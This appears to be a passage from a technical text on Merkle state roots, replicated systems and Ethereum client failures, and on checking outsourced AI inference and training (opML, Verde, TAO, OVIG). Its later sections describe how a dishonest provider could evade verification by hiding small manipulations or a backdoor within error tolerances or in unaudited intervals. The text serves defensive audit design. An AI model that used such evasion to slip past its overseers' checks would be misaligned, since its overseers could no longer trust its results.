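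A company that logs every action of its AI agents will face the same volume problem. If the agents place hundreds of orders a day, nobody will spot one unapproved purchase by scrolling through the log. The monitor needs a precise rule, such as an alert for every order above €5,000 that wasn't approved beforehand, and somebody has to test that the alert fires.

The detection, which Cloudflare called "a lucky one", also depended on Fina's decision to log the certificates. Browsers require receipts from logs, but most programs that connect to 1.1.1.1 for name lookups do not. Any of those programs that trusted Fina would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had not logged them.

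## One root for a whole changing state: replicated systems since 1999

No consistency proof can connect the purchasing system's 09:00 root with its 09:04 root, because the new budget replaced the old one. An auditor who holds both roots knows something changed, but not whether the chair order accounts for all of it. To find out, the auditor could load the 09:00 state, replay the logged events, and compare the resulting root with the 09:04 root. This works only if the program gives the same result every time. Designers of replicated systems, in which several machines keep copies of the same data, have studied the conditions for this since at least the 1980s.

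### Same start, same order, same program

A replicated service runs the same program on several machines, called replicas. The program holds a state and changes it only when a request arrives. Suppose the program is deterministic, meaning its result depends only on the state and the request. Then replicas that start in the same state and execute the same requests in the same order hold the same state after every request. If they also use the same canonical encoding, they compute the same state root. Computer scientists call this approach state machine replication.

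The order of requests matters even when every replica works perfectly. For example, a program with a budget of €10,000 might accept any purchase that the remaining budget covers. If one replica receives a request for €6,000 of chairs and then one for €8,000 of laptops, it accepts the chairs and refuses the laptops. A replica that receives the same requests in the opposite order accepts only the laptops, so the two end up with different purchases and different remaining budgets.

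Barbara Liskov's group at MIT developed a replication protocol in the 1980s that kept a service running when some replicas crashed. As Liskov recounts in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, the group later extended it to handle Byzantine faults, in which a replica may behave arbitrarily, for instance because an intruder controls it. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes the extended protocol, which tolerates f faulty replicas out of 3f + 1.

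A service needs four replicas in total to tolerate one faulty replica. It has to be able to proceed with three answers, because the faulty replica may stay silent. But the silent replica may instead be an honest one with a slow connection, in which case one of the three answers may be false, though the two honest answers still outnumber it. With only three replicas, the service would have to proceed with two answers, and if one were false, it couldn't tell which.

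One replica, the primary, proposes a position in the sequence for each request. The replicas then exchange two rounds of messages, and each executes the request only after three of the four, itself included, have confirmed the position. A dishonest primary therefore can't make honest replicas execute different requests at the same position. The client accepts a result once two replicas have sent it, since at least one of them must be honest.

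### Checkpoint digests

The replicas cannot keep all these messages forever, and a replica that was offline needs a state from which it can safely continue. In Castro and Liskov's protocol, each replica computes a digest of its whole state at regular intervals, such as every 100 requests. It signs the digest with the number of the last request and sends both to the others. Once a replica has collected 2f + 1 matching digests (from three of the four replicas when f = 1), it can discard the earlier messages. At most one of those three signers is faulty, so at least two honest replicas reached this state.

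A replica that has fallen behind can then fetch the state from another replica and check it against the signed digests. To avoid sending the whole state, Castro and Liskov suggest dividing it into parts and labelling each part with the last request that changed it.

"Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance" (1999) describes a replicated file service whose state digest was a sum of hashes rather than a Merkle root. The service divided its state into 512-byte blocks, hashed each block together with its number, and added the hashes modulo a large integer. When a block changed, the replica subtracted the old hash from the sum and added the new one. This took little work in the main benchmark, where an average of 182 blocks changed between checkpoints.

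A sum is enough for comparing whole states, but it gives no short proof for a single block. A server could send a client one block and the sum of all the other hashes, but it could choose that sum to make any false block fit. In a tree, the supplied hashes pass through the hash function again on the way to the root, so the server can't work backwards from the root to find hashes that fit a false block. The file service also used the hash function MD5, which is no longer suitable because researchers published collisions for it in 2004.

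On a benchmark that imitates software development, the replicated service took 3% longer than the standard file system of the time, and 26% longer than the same service without replication. Castro and Liskov measured only runs in which nothing failed. Their prototype did not yet include the procedure for replacing a faulty primary, so the figures do not measure how much recovery slows the service.

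### A fixed address for every item

Ethereum, a public blockchain that started in 2015, applies the same idea to all its users' accounts. Each block contains a list of transactions, and its header contains the state root over all accounts after those transactions. Every full node, a computer that checks the chain for itself, executes the transactions and rejects the block if the resulting root differs from the one in the header.

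The tree from the purchasing example is a poor fit for a state that constantly gains new accounts. If the memory store inserted a ninth item between items 2 and 3, every later item would move one place to the right and most of the hashes would change. A keyed tree avoids this by giving each item a position determined by its key, such as an account number. Homoliak and Szalachowski describe the Merkle Patricia trie, the keyed tree that Ethereum uses. A lookup starts at the root and follows the key one symbol at a time. With hexadecimal keys, each branching node has sixteen slots, and an occupied slot contains the hash of the next node. A single node covers any stretch of the key that has no branches.

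Suppose the memory store keeps manager approvals in such a tree, under two-digit order numbers. The chairs have number 3a, some desks 3f and some lamps 7c. In slightly simplified form:

```
root node:  slot 3 = hash of node A
            slot 7 = hash of leaf 7c (lamps)
node A:     slot a = hash of leaf 3a (chairs)
            slot f = hash of leaf 3f (desks)
            all other slots in both nodes are empty
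```

If the manager changes the approval for the desks, the memory store rehashes leaf 3f, node A and the root. The leaves for the chairs and lamps keep their hashes.

With a million evenly spread keys, a path through sixteen-way nodes is about five levels long, compared with twenty in a binary tree. The proofs are longer, however, because the verifier needs the other fifteen slots at each level. These can add up to 75 hashes, or 2,400 bytes, almost four times as much as in a binary tree.

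The shape of this tree depends only on which keys it contains, so two replicas that enter the same approvals in different orders get the same root. Many databases use search trees that rearrange themselves as they grow, and their final shape can depend on insertion order. Replicas that hashed those trees node by node could have the same contents but different roots.

### Proving that an approval does not exist

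The monitor needs to check whether a manager approved order 35, for the laptops. An inclusion proof can't help, because there may be no approval to include. In a log that lists approvals in order of arrival, the monitor would have to read every entry.

In the keyed tree, the memory store sends the root node and node A. The monitor hashes the root node and checks that it gets the state root. It hashes node A and finds the same hash in slot 3 of the root node. Slot 5 of node A is empty, so the committed state contains no approval under 35. If the monitor asked about order 70 instead, slot 7 of the root node would lead to a leaf with the full key 7c, so the tree has nothing under 70 either.

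Some systems get the same kind of proof from an ordinary Merkle tree over a sorted list. To show that order 50 is missing, the operator presents the neighbouring leaves 3f and 7c, because 50 would have to be between them. The verifier has to trust that the operator sorted the list. A dishonest operator could put 50 at the end, after 7c, then prove to the auditor that it is present and to the monitor that it is absent. This can't happen in the keyed tree if verifiers always follow the path set by the key, since that path ends in either an approval or a gap. If an employee filed an approval under the wrong order number, it would still count as missing.

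### Where two copies part

Suppose the company turns the planner and the monitor into replicas. Both start from the 09:00 state, so this time the monitor has policy version 7. Both then process the 09:04 chair order. But the planner runs an older version of the update program, which lowers the budget when goods arrive, while the monitor's version lowers it as soon as the tool runner places the order.

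The two roots differ, so the components exchange hashes one level at a time:

| Exchange | Equal | Different |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N(5,8) | N(1,4) |
| 2 | N(1,2) | N(3,4) |
| 3 | L4 (orders) | L3 (budget) |

After three exchanges, the planner and the monitor have found the item that differs, which is the budget. The planner's copy has €10,000 and the monitor's has €4,000. In a binary tree of a million items, finding one difference would take twenty exchanges.

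The hashes cannot show which figure is right, so someone has to look up the company's accounting rule. If the company counts money as spent only on delivery, the planner's figure is right and the monitor will block purchases the company can afford.

Dynamo, a database Amazon described in 2007, uses this kind of search to repair copies. It keeps each item on several machines and accepts new data even when some are unreachable, so copies drift apart. Each machine maintains a Merkle tree for every range of keys it stores. Two machines that share a range compare roots, follow the branches that differ, and update only the items that are out of date. The databases Cassandra and Riak adopted the method.

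Dynamo decides which copy to keep using separate version information attached to each item. If one version descends from the other, Dynamo keeps the newer one. If two clients changed the item independently, the application has to merge the results, as a web shop might combine two versions of a shopping cart. Amazon designed Dynamo for its own machines and assumed that none of them was hostile. A machine that forged its version information could spread false data through the same repair process.

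Castro and Liskov's protocol chooses a state by counting matching digests. This would be a poor way to settle the budget question, because if three of the four components ran the old update program, they would outvote the monitor regardless of the accounting rule.

### Equal states with unequal roots

Components can also get different roots when nothing is wrong. The table lists common causes and their remedies:

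| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Order of fields | budget before currency, or after it | sort the field names |
| Order of a collection | the same three suppliers in different orders | sort lists whose order has no meaning |
| Floating-point arithmetic | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001 | store whole cents |
| Unicode | "é" as one character, or as "e" plus an accent | convert text to one form before storing it |
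| Missing values | an empty list of approvals, or no list | allow only one of the two |
| Local clocks | each component enters its own time | record one time with the request |
| Moment of reading | one copy from before an order, one from after | read at an agreed request number |

The JSON scheme of Rundgren and colleagues standardizes field order and the written form of each number. It can't reconcile the sums in the third row, because the two components hold different numbers. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, and the rounding depends on the order in which the program adds them. The scheme also leaves both forms of "é" unchanged.

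The 2020 specification of CBOR, a binary format for the same kind of data as JSON, includes rules for deterministic encoding. An encoder must use the shortest form of each number, state the length of every list in advance, and sort field names by their encoded bytes. The whole number 4000 and the floating-point number 4000.0 still have different encodings under these rules, which also do not require converting text to a single Unicode form. A team that adopts CBOR therefore needs a few rules of its own, such as storing all amounts as whole cents.

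Castro and Liskov's file service records when each file last changed, so the states of honest replicas would diverge if each read its own clock. The primary therefore proposes a time with each request. Each replica uses the larger of this time and a value just above the latest time so far, so that time never runs backwards. A faulty primary can still send all replicas the same wrong time, and matching digests don't reveal the error. Castro and Liskov require a fixed rule that lets replicas recognise a wrong value. Where that isn't enough, 2f + 1 replicas can each propose a time, and all take the median.

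The planner's language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the other components should record its answer once and treat it as an input, like the time, instead of querying the model again.

The last row of the table is probably the easiest to overlook. Suppose the memory store computes a root while the tool runner is ordering chairs, and reads the budget just before the order and the list of orders just after. The root then covers a full budget of €10,000 and a chair order for €6,000, a state the system was never in. An auditor who replayed the log would never reach that root and might suspect fraud.

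Replicas avoid this by taking every checkpoint after a particular request instead of at a particular time. The service can keep running while it computes the digest. Castro and Liskov's file service marked all blocks at the checkpoint and saved the old contents of each block before first changing it (copy-on-write). The service then used the saved version to compute the digest and to make any copy for another replica.

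The purchasing system may keep its data in several stores that do not share a single sequence of requests. K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published a method in 1985 for taking a consistent snapshot of such a system. One component records its own state and sends a marker to every component it is connected to. Each recipient records its state when the first marker arrives and passes markers on. If a message reaches a component after it has recorded its state but before the marker arrives on the same connection, the snapshot counts that message as in transit. The method requires connections that deliver messages in order. The snapshot is consistent because it never shows an order as received without also showing that it was sent, although the system may not have been in exactly that state at any instant.

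### Geth and Parity, November 2016

Castro and Liskov assumed that replicas fail independently, and suggested having different teams write different versions of the program to make this more likely. Ethereum has several such versions, called clients. In Ethereum's first months, disagreements between clients exposed faults in Geth, the most widely used one. Steiner (2015), in *Security alert [consensus issue]*, reported that a fault in the way Geth deleted account data, which the C++ and Python clients did not have, caused a disagreement at block 116,522 on 20 August. In September, Steiner (2015), in *Security Alert*, warned that an earlier security patch could itself make Geth produce an invalid state root.

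The split of November 2016 began with empty accounts. An attacker had found a cheap way to create about 19 million of them, according to ethos.dev. An empty account and a nonexistent one are much the same to a user, but only the empty one occupies a place in the tree, so they lead to different state roots. On 22 November, Ethereum introduced a rule that any transaction touching an empty account would remove it. Within two days, transactions had removed around 4 million.

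Each Ethereum transaction comes with a limited amount of gas, a fee for computation. Under an older rule, if the gas runs out, the client has to undo whatever the transaction changed. At block 2,686,351, on 24 November, a transaction touched an empty account and then ran out of gas. Geth removed the account anyway, while Parity, the other main client, restored it. Their states therefore differed, and the network split in two.

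Buterin (2016), in *Security alert [11/24/2016]*, attributed the split to Geth's failure to undo the deletion. Miners added about 165 blocks to Geth's branch before abandoning it, and they lost the rewards and fees from those blocks. Most of the transactions were probably on both branches. A new version of Geth, released within a day, followed Parity's branch.

This outcome makes the written rule look clearer than it was. Nick Johnson, a Geth developer, told the news site CCN that the proposal did not explicitly define the correct behaviour. According to ethos.dev, someone commenting on an earlier draft had asked whether a failed transaction would still delete empty accounts. The two teams had filled this gap differently, like the two update programs in the purchasing example.

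Parity also failed to restore the account in one rare case, when a call to one of Ethereum's built-in functions ran out of gas. This happened at block 2,675,119, some 11,000 blocks before the split. According to ethos.dev, Parity's error would have split the network there if Geth had been working correctly. Instead, both clients broke the rule in the same way, so their roots matched, the block was accepted, and the error went unnoticed.

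By the time the developers understood this, undoing the error would have meant rewinding the chain, so they copied the error into Geth instead. CoinDesk's *How Developers Are Responding to Ethereum's Unexpected Fork* quotes Péter Szilágyi of Geth, who said the team was trying to "introduce the Parity bug into Geth". The new Geth has a special case that reproduces Parity's mistake, and therefore also reproduces the history that both clients had already accepted.

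Buterin advised exchanges and other users with much at stake to run several clients and stop automatically if the clients drifted more than about ten blocks apart. The same precaution makes sense for different versions of one program. On 11 November 2020, somebody deliberately triggered a split between older and newer versions of Geth. karalabe (2020), in *Geth v1.9.17 Post Mortem*, traced the split to a fault introduced a year earlier in how Geth copied an area of memory. A company that updates its planner this week and its monitor next week runs a similar risk between the two updates.

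### Holesky, February 2025

The Ethereum clients Geth and Parity produced different results, so their users noticed the problem quickly. But on Holesky, a public network for testing Ethereum software, most clients accepted the same invalid block.

Ethereum's validators, who have replaced miners, put up deposits and vote on blocks. A block becomes final once validators holding two thirds of the total deposits have supported it for long enough. Since an upgrade called Pectra, clients search each block for messages from the deposit contract, the program that receives new validators' deposits, and put the deposits in a list of requests. The block header contains a hash of this list, separate from the state root.

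The contract has a different address on each network. Beiko and Havel (2025) found in *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem* that Geth, Nethermind and Besu did not have the Holesky address. Some clients used the address from Ethereum's main network, and others had no setting and defaulted to an all-zero address. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* notes that this error affected three of the five client teams.

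Pectra went live on Holesky on 24 February 2025. Shortly afterwards, a validator proposed a block that contained a deposit but had an empty list of requests. Geth, Nethermind and Besu looked for deposits at the wrong address, found none, and accepted the block. Erigon and Reth found the deposit and rejected it, according to EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident*. One of the error messages in Beiko and Havel's timeline gives two hashes of the request list. The hash in the block begins with e3b0c442, as does the SHA-256 hash of an empty input, while the client that raised the error computed a hash beginning with 12e7307c. The message includes no state root mismatch.

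More than two thirds of the validators relied on the three faulty clients, so the invalid block quickly won enough votes to pass the first of two stages towards becoming final. The developers found the cause within an hour and released corrected versions, but the votes remained. Lighthouse is a program that follows the votes to choose between branches. Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that once a block has passed the first stage, Lighthouse ignores any branch that does not descend from it. Lighthouse nodes therefore couldn't move to the valid branch, even though it was available. The team added a setting that let operators enter the invalid block's hash by hand, so that their nodes would reject that block and everything built on it.

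Ethereum penalises contradictory votes, so validators who had voted for the invalid branch could be penalised if they then voted for the valid one. On 28 February, the teams asked validators to accept the penalties and switch together, but too few of them did. The network did not produce final blocks again until 10 March, two weeks after the upgrade. Beiko and Havel estimated that the queue of validators then waiting to leave would take about a year and a half to clear, while the Ethereum Foundation (2025) estimated a year. The developers opened a new test network, Hoodi, to replace Holesky.

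Castro and Liskov had warned that their protocol could not mask an error that occurs in all replicas. On Holesky, an error in somewhat more than two thirds was enough to cause a failure. According to a 2020 review of their paper, also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, separate teams may not offer reliable protection because developers tend to make similar mistakes. The Holesky teams also worked from the same incomplete proposal for the new deposit procedure, which gave only the address on the main network, according to ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses*. The Besu team recommended that clients avoid default values and stop with an error when a setting is missing.

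Client teams are also adding a command that shows a client's settings, so that operators can check them before an upgrade. Comparing clients would have revealed the problem on Holesky, since two of the five had the right address. If all five had copied the same wrong address, only a check against the contract's real address would have revealed it. The purchasing system has the same weakness. If an old template gives the planner, the tool runner and the monitor an approval limit of €10,000 instead of €5,000, their roots will match and the laptop purchase will be allowed. To catch this, the company has to compare the limit in the committed state with the policy its managers signed.

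## Checking that a committed state was computed correctly

An auditor who replays a month of purchasing events and compares the roots repeats all the work of the original run. This takes little computation for budgets and lists of orders. But the planner runs on a large language model, so repeating its work requires the same expensive processors that the company used, and repeating the model's training requires far more. Companies often hire an outside provider to run or train models, and the provider could save money by running a smaller model or skipping part of the training. It could commit to every intermediate state even if it had computed some of them incorrectly.

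In 2011 the cryptographers Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum proposed refereed delegation, a way to check whether a result is correct with very little computation. A client gives the same program to at least two providers. If their results match, the client accepts them. If not, a referee finds the first step on which the providers differ and recomputes only that step.

### Ten rounds and one recomputed step

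Suppose the company asks two outside firms, A and B, to work out the state at the end of the month. Both start from the same state and process the same 1,024 events. Each firm computes the state root after every event, builds a second Merkle tree with these 1,024 roots as its leaves, and sends that tree's root to the auditor. This root commits the firm to its entire computation, so it can't change its account of an early step in response to how a dispute develops. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) uses the same arrangement, with a tree over each state and another over the whole run.

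The two values differ, so the auditor searches down the tree, as the planner and the monitor did to find the differing budget. Either firm might cheat, so in each round he checks that the two hashes it reveals really hash to the node above. Where both halves differ, he takes the left one, which covers the earlier events. If the firms first differ after event 700, the search goes like this:

| Round | Events under the left-hand hash | Left-hand hashes | Still in dispute |
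|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–512 | equal | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 513–768 | different | 513–768 |
| 3 | 513–640 | equal | 641–768 |
| 4 | 641–704 | different | 641–704 |
| 5 | 641–672 | equal | 673–704 |
| 6 | 673–688 | equal | 689–704 |
| 7 | 689–696 | equal | 697–704 |
| 8 | 697–700 | different | 697–700 |
| 9 | 697–698 | equal | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | equal | 700 |

The firms agree on the state after event 699 but disagree on the state after event 700, an order of desks for €300. The auditor asks for the items that this event changes (the budget and the list of orders), with inclusion proofs against the agreed root. He applies the update program to them and computes the new root, which at most one of the firms can have reported. He processes one event instead of 1,024, and would still recompute only one step in a run of a million.

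An honest firm can't lose this dispute. All its roots are correct, so any state the two firms agree on is correct. Wherever the other firm lies, one step must go from a root both firms share to a root that only the other firm claims. When the auditor recomputes that step, the result will be the honest firm's root.

### Someone has to be watching

This method requires at least one firm to be honest. If both firms report the same false result, there is no dispute and the auditor learns nothing. If they report different false results, the search exposes one firm and the auditor accepts the other's result. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limitation for their own version of the method in *Verde*.

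Hiring two firms for every run also doubles the bill. Under optimistic verification, one provider publishes a result and puts down a deposit, and the result stands unless somebody challenges it within a fixed period. The honest party now also has to be watching during that period. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, note that blockchain systems often keep this period open for several days, because congestion or censorship can delay a challenger's messages. The purchasing company couldn't hold every order that long, so it could use this method only to audit orders afterward.

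*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) describes a design for running machine-learning models under the supervision of a blockchain. It calculates that with ten validators, each dishonest with a probability of one half, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest. This treats the validators as independent, but three of five client teams on Holesky had made the same mistake, and validators who rent machines from the same cloud company or run the same software could also fail together.

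Honest validators may also stop checking because it doesn't pay. Suppose a check costs a validator €1, and catching a false result leaves him €100 better off than missing it. If providers cheat less than once in a hundred results, checking loses money on average. A validator who cares only about money will then stop checking, which makes cheating profitable. Conway and colleagues propose testing whether validators are paying attention. Each validator hashes the result together with his own address and must respond publicly if the hash falls below a threshold. Only someone who has the result can tell whether he must respond, and any validator who fails to respond when required pays a penalty.

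In the paper's example, a check costs $0.001, the chance of having to respond is one in a thousand, and the penalty is $1. The expected penalty then equals the cost of checking, but the paper's theorem requires it to be higher, so a real system would need a somewhat larger penalty. A lazy validator might also get the result from a friend.

Kong and colleagues consider two providers who agree in advance on a made-up answer. Their scheme pays the winner of a dispute far more than it pays two providers whose answers match, so each has a reason to break the agreement and do the work. The scheme fails if the two can sign a binding contract to share the winner's payment.

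### From single instructions to neural networks

The first version of opML narrowed each dispute down to one processor instruction, which a program on the Ethereum blockchain could recompute. This required running the whole calculation on a simple simulated computer. Its memory was a Merkle tree with 27 levels and 32-byte leaves, which limited it to 4 gigabytes. One version of Meta's LLaMA language model needed about 26 gigabytes for its seven billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The simulated computer also couldn't use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that make large models practical.

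Conway and colleagues therefore split the search in two. A neural network is a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplication, which the parties can run at nearly full speed on ordinary hardware. They first search for the operator on which they differ. Only this operator runs on the simulated computer, which fetches the parts of the model it needs and drops them afterwards. A second search then finds the disputed instruction.

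Verde, which researchers at the company Gensyn developed with academic colleagues, applies the same idea to training. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. The state after each step consists of the parameters and some running values that the training rule needs for the next step. Hashing this state takes about 15 seconds on a laptop-class processor for a model with eight billion parameters, so hashing after every step would take a lot of time.

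In Verde's first phase, the providers search for the first training step where their states differ. In a run of 8,000 steps with 20 checkpoints, each provider saves its state every 400 steps. If the final states differ, the providers send the referee all 20 hashes at once, which is quicker than a binary search for so few. They then rerun the first 400-step interval that ends in different states, hashing every 20th state. Within it, they rerun the first 20-step interval that ends in different states, hashing every state. This repeats a little over 5% of the training. Saving 100 checkpoints instead would reduce the repeated work to about 1%, but for the eight-billion-parameter model it would raise storage from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

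The second phase finds the first operator within that step on which the two providers differ. For each operator, a provider records the operation, the operators it is connected to, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The Merkle root over these records is the checkpoint hash that the provider already sent in the first phase, so the provider can't change the records now. The referee looks at the first record that differs. If the operation or the connections differ, the referee compares them with the model the client ordered. If an input differs, the referee asks for an inclusion proof from the previous checkpoint, or looks at the outputs of an earlier operator on which both providers agree. The referee has to run the operator only if the inputs match and the outputs differ, and Arun and colleagues estimate that running one operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run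 the model.

### Why honest computers get different bytes

These searches assume that two honest providers always get the same bytes. Ordinary AI hardware doesn't ensure this, because floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, rounding each time, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

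Each number in the product of two matrices is a sum, often of thousands of terms, and a GPU divides the work among many threads. GPUs with different numbers of cores may group the terms differently, so their results differ in the last few digits and hash to completely different values. A referee comparing the hashes would see a dispute even if both providers were honest.

The designers of opML avoided the problem with fixed-point numbers, which hold a set number of decimal places, and with software that imitates floating-point hardware identically on every machine. Fixed-point numbers cost some accuracy. Arun and colleagues kept ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers but fixed the order of the additions. In their library, RepOps, a GPU can work on many entries of a matrix at once, but it adds the terms within each entry one after another. The table shows how much longer the models took than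 with the standard software:

| Model and task | T4, 16 GB | A100, 40 GB | A100, 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, inference | 74% | 84% | – |
| DistilBERT, training | 258% | 312% | – |
| Llama 1B, inference | 218% | 58% | – |
| Llama 1B, training | 374% | 67% | – |
| Llama 8B, inference | – | – | 98% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuning | – | – | 126% |

Even in the best case, two providers that each take 58% longer together use more than three times the computation of a single unverified run. Arun and colleagues tested only runs on one GPU with 32-bit numbers. Large models run on many GPUs, often with 16-bit numbers, and the library doesn't yet coordinate the order of additions across GPUs.

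In 2026, a model's answer is much easier to reproduce on the same kind of machine than on a different kind. A server handles many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, so the same prompt may get a different answer when the server is busy. Some serving software now has a mode that keeps the order fixed for any batch size, but it runs more slowly. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) switched on the standard deterministic settings for Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, and measured only 0.3% more delay. These settings don't make A100 and H100 GPUs produce identical results, though, and Yao and colleagues consider it impractical to force a match because that means giving up the chip makers' own fast software.

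An auditor who can rent the same GPU model and install the same software as the company may be able to compare hashes. The auditor also needs the random seed, since language models usually pick among likely words at random. If the GPU model is no longer for rent, they need a method that tolerates small differences in the results.

### Error bounds instead of equality

In TAO, an output passes if it differs from the challenger's own result by no more than rounding could cause. The model's owner publishes Merkle roots over the parameters and over the structure of the network, and a tolerance for each operator. The provider publishes a hash over these roots, the input and the output. A challenger whose result differs from the provider's by more than the tolerances allow can open a dispute. The provider then divides the network into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose output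 is outside the tolerances. They repeat this with the chosen part until a single operator is left.

Yao and colleagues use two kinds of tolerance. One comes from the theory of rounding errors. If u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2<sup>−24</sup> for 32-bit numbers, then

```
error of a sum of n terms  ≤  about (n − 1) · u · (sum of the absolute values)
```

In practice, rounding errors are both positive and negative, so they partly cancel. If they are independent, the factor (n − 1) · u falls to about 4 · √n · u, with 99.93% confidence. For a sum of 4,096 terms, the factor falls from 0.00024 to 0.000015.

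The other kind of limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, recorded the largest differences for each operator, and multiplied them by three. They set limits for the whole distribution of differences, including the median and the extremes, so that a provider can't hide many medium-sized changes below a high maximum. For language models, these limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones.

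To test the tolerances, they acted as a dishonest provider who knows all of them and adds small errors throughout the network to change its answer. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The ranges cover five groups of target answers, from ones the model had almost chosen to very unlikely ones.

| Model | Measured limits | Theory, with cancelling | Theory, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
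| BERT-large (text) | 0% | 0% | 14.6–58.6% |
| ResNet-152 (images) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B (language model) | 0% | 0.6–2.4% | 6.4–12.6% |

No attack succeeded, even when Yao and colleagues tripled the measured limits, and a thousand honest runs caused no false disputes. Zero successes in 1,250 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.24%, and someone may find a better attack.

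The two tolerances depend on different kinds of trust. Anyone can verify a proof of whether an output lies within the theoretical bound, so one honest watcher is enough to expose a provider that swapped in a smaller model. If the output is within that bound but outside the measured limits, a committee reruns the operator and votes, so catching the most careful cheats requires an honest majority.

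If nobody objects, the provider runs the model at nearly normal speed. Locating the disputed operator took the challenger 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as one pass through the network. When each round split the disputed computation into two parts, the four models tested, including the image generator Stable Diffusion, needed 11 to 13 rounds. With twelve parts, BERT-large needed about three.

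TAO can fail an honest provider that uses a new GPU or a new version of the software, because the provider's rounding errors may exceed the published limits until someone remeasures those limits. It also treats undeclared shortcuts, such as storing parameters with fewer bits, as violations. The challenger has to be able to rerun the model, so most outsiders can't challenge a result if the parameters are secret.

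Near-ties are harder to handle. If the planner rates "laptops" and "desks" almost equally, a permitted difference in the ninth digit can change the word it picks and all the text after it. Yao and colleagues suggest a tie-breaking rule that the owner publishes in advance. Their tests on Qwen3-8B covered only the choice of a single next word, so it is not yet known how well the rule works for an agent's long outputs.

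### Spot checks on a training run

A training run may have a million steps, and replaying all of them would double the computation. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) replays a random sample. Before training starts, the client publishes the Merkle roots of the initial model and the training data, along with the training rule, the random seeds and the order of the data. Together these determine what every step should do. The provider trains the model and saves its state at regular intervals, for example every 2,000 steps. At the end, the provider publishes the root of the finished model and another root over the whole sequence of saved states.

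A public source of randomness selects the intervals to check only after the provider has committed to the saved states. A million steps make 500 intervals of 2,000 steps each, and a 5% audit checks 25 of them. For each one, the provider reveals the saved states at both ends, with inclusion proofs. A committee of five reruns the steps from the first state and compares its result with the second.

The committee compares gradients, which the training rule uses to update each parameter in the next step. It computes them at its own end state and at the provider's, using the same data. Su and colleagues found that comparing the parameters themselves was less reliable, because the training rule can shrink the trace a manipulation leaves in them. They set limits in advance on how much the gradients could differ, using three times the limits derived from honest runs on various GPUs.

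The tests covered four ways of cheating on each of four models. The provider dropped one of ten portions of data from a step, reused an old gradient, calculated with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, or altered the input data. In each test, 200 of 1,000 intervals were tampered with, and the check caught all 200 without rejecting any honest ones. In a separate test, the check applied limits from one dataset to another and rejected 1.1% of the honest intervals.

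A more careful attack nudged the model towards chosen wrong answers. Without any check, it succeeded for 86% of targets on Qwen3-4B. None succeeded when the provider had to stay within the limits. An older method that measures a single overall distance between the parameters did much worse with long intervals, and at 2,000 steps every attack on Qwen3-4B got past it.

These detection rates apply only to intervals that the committee opens. If the provider cheats in one interval out of 500 and the committee opens 25, the chance of catching it is 5%. The chance rises to about 40% if the provider cheats in ten intervals and about 93% if it cheats in fifty. A provider that cheats throughout the run will almost certainly be caught, but inserting a backdoor may not take many intervals. In another of Su and colleagues' experiments, the attacker manipulated 100 steps per target in a run of 10,000.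 All ten attacks on the image model worked, while its accuracy on a standard test fell from 93.14% to 93.06%. Such a change might fade over a million steps, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that.

The main defence against rare cheating is the provider's deposit, which it loses if an opened interval fails. In Su and colleagues' example, a 5% audit requires a deposit of about $493, and a 1% audit requires about $2,436. Deposits of this size can deter a provider that wants to save on electricity, but probably not an attacker who would gain a million dollars from a backdoor in a bank's model. To deter that attacker, the client would have to demand a much larger deposit or open every interval.

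Su and colleagues calculated the overhead of verifying a fine-tuning run that trained 25 million of Qwen3-4B's roughly four billion parameters. With the state saved every 2,000 steps and a 5% audit, verification added 14.3% to the computation and required about 46 gigabytes of storage, compared with 90 terabytes for saving every step. Training the whole model would require far larger saved states.

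### Proofs and protected processors

A company that keeps its model secret can't let challengers rerun it. One alternative is a zero-knowledge proof of inference, in which the company commits to the parameters, runs the model, and attaches a short proof that the output follows from the committed parameters and the input. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people often call any short proof of a computation "zero-knowledge", though strictly the term means that the proof reveals nothing about the secret data.

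To make the proof, the provider translates the calculation into a huge system of equations and shows that its committed intermediate values satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the proof in seconds, without a second provider or an honest watcher. The method is secure only if certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, much as a Merkle root is secure only if nobody can find a collision.

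The provider has to produce the proof, which is slow. Conway and colleagues cited a proving time of about 80 minutes for a language model with one million parameters. By 2024, according to Arun and colleagues, a pass through a network with 125 million parameters took a little over a minute to prove, and a single training step about 15 minutes. Despite this quick progress, they estimated that proving a program still took at least 10,000 times as much work as running it. In 2026 Yao and colleagues reported proving times of tens of seconds for small image networks and tens of minutes for large language models, with up to a terabyte of memory. Proving every decision would make a planner that writes several hundred words per decision far too slow, but a company could prove a few disputed decisions afterwards.

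The equations use whole numbers, so most systems first convert the model from floating-point numbers. The proof covers only the converted model. If the company serves the original, the two may give different answers, and the proof does not verify the answer that customers received.

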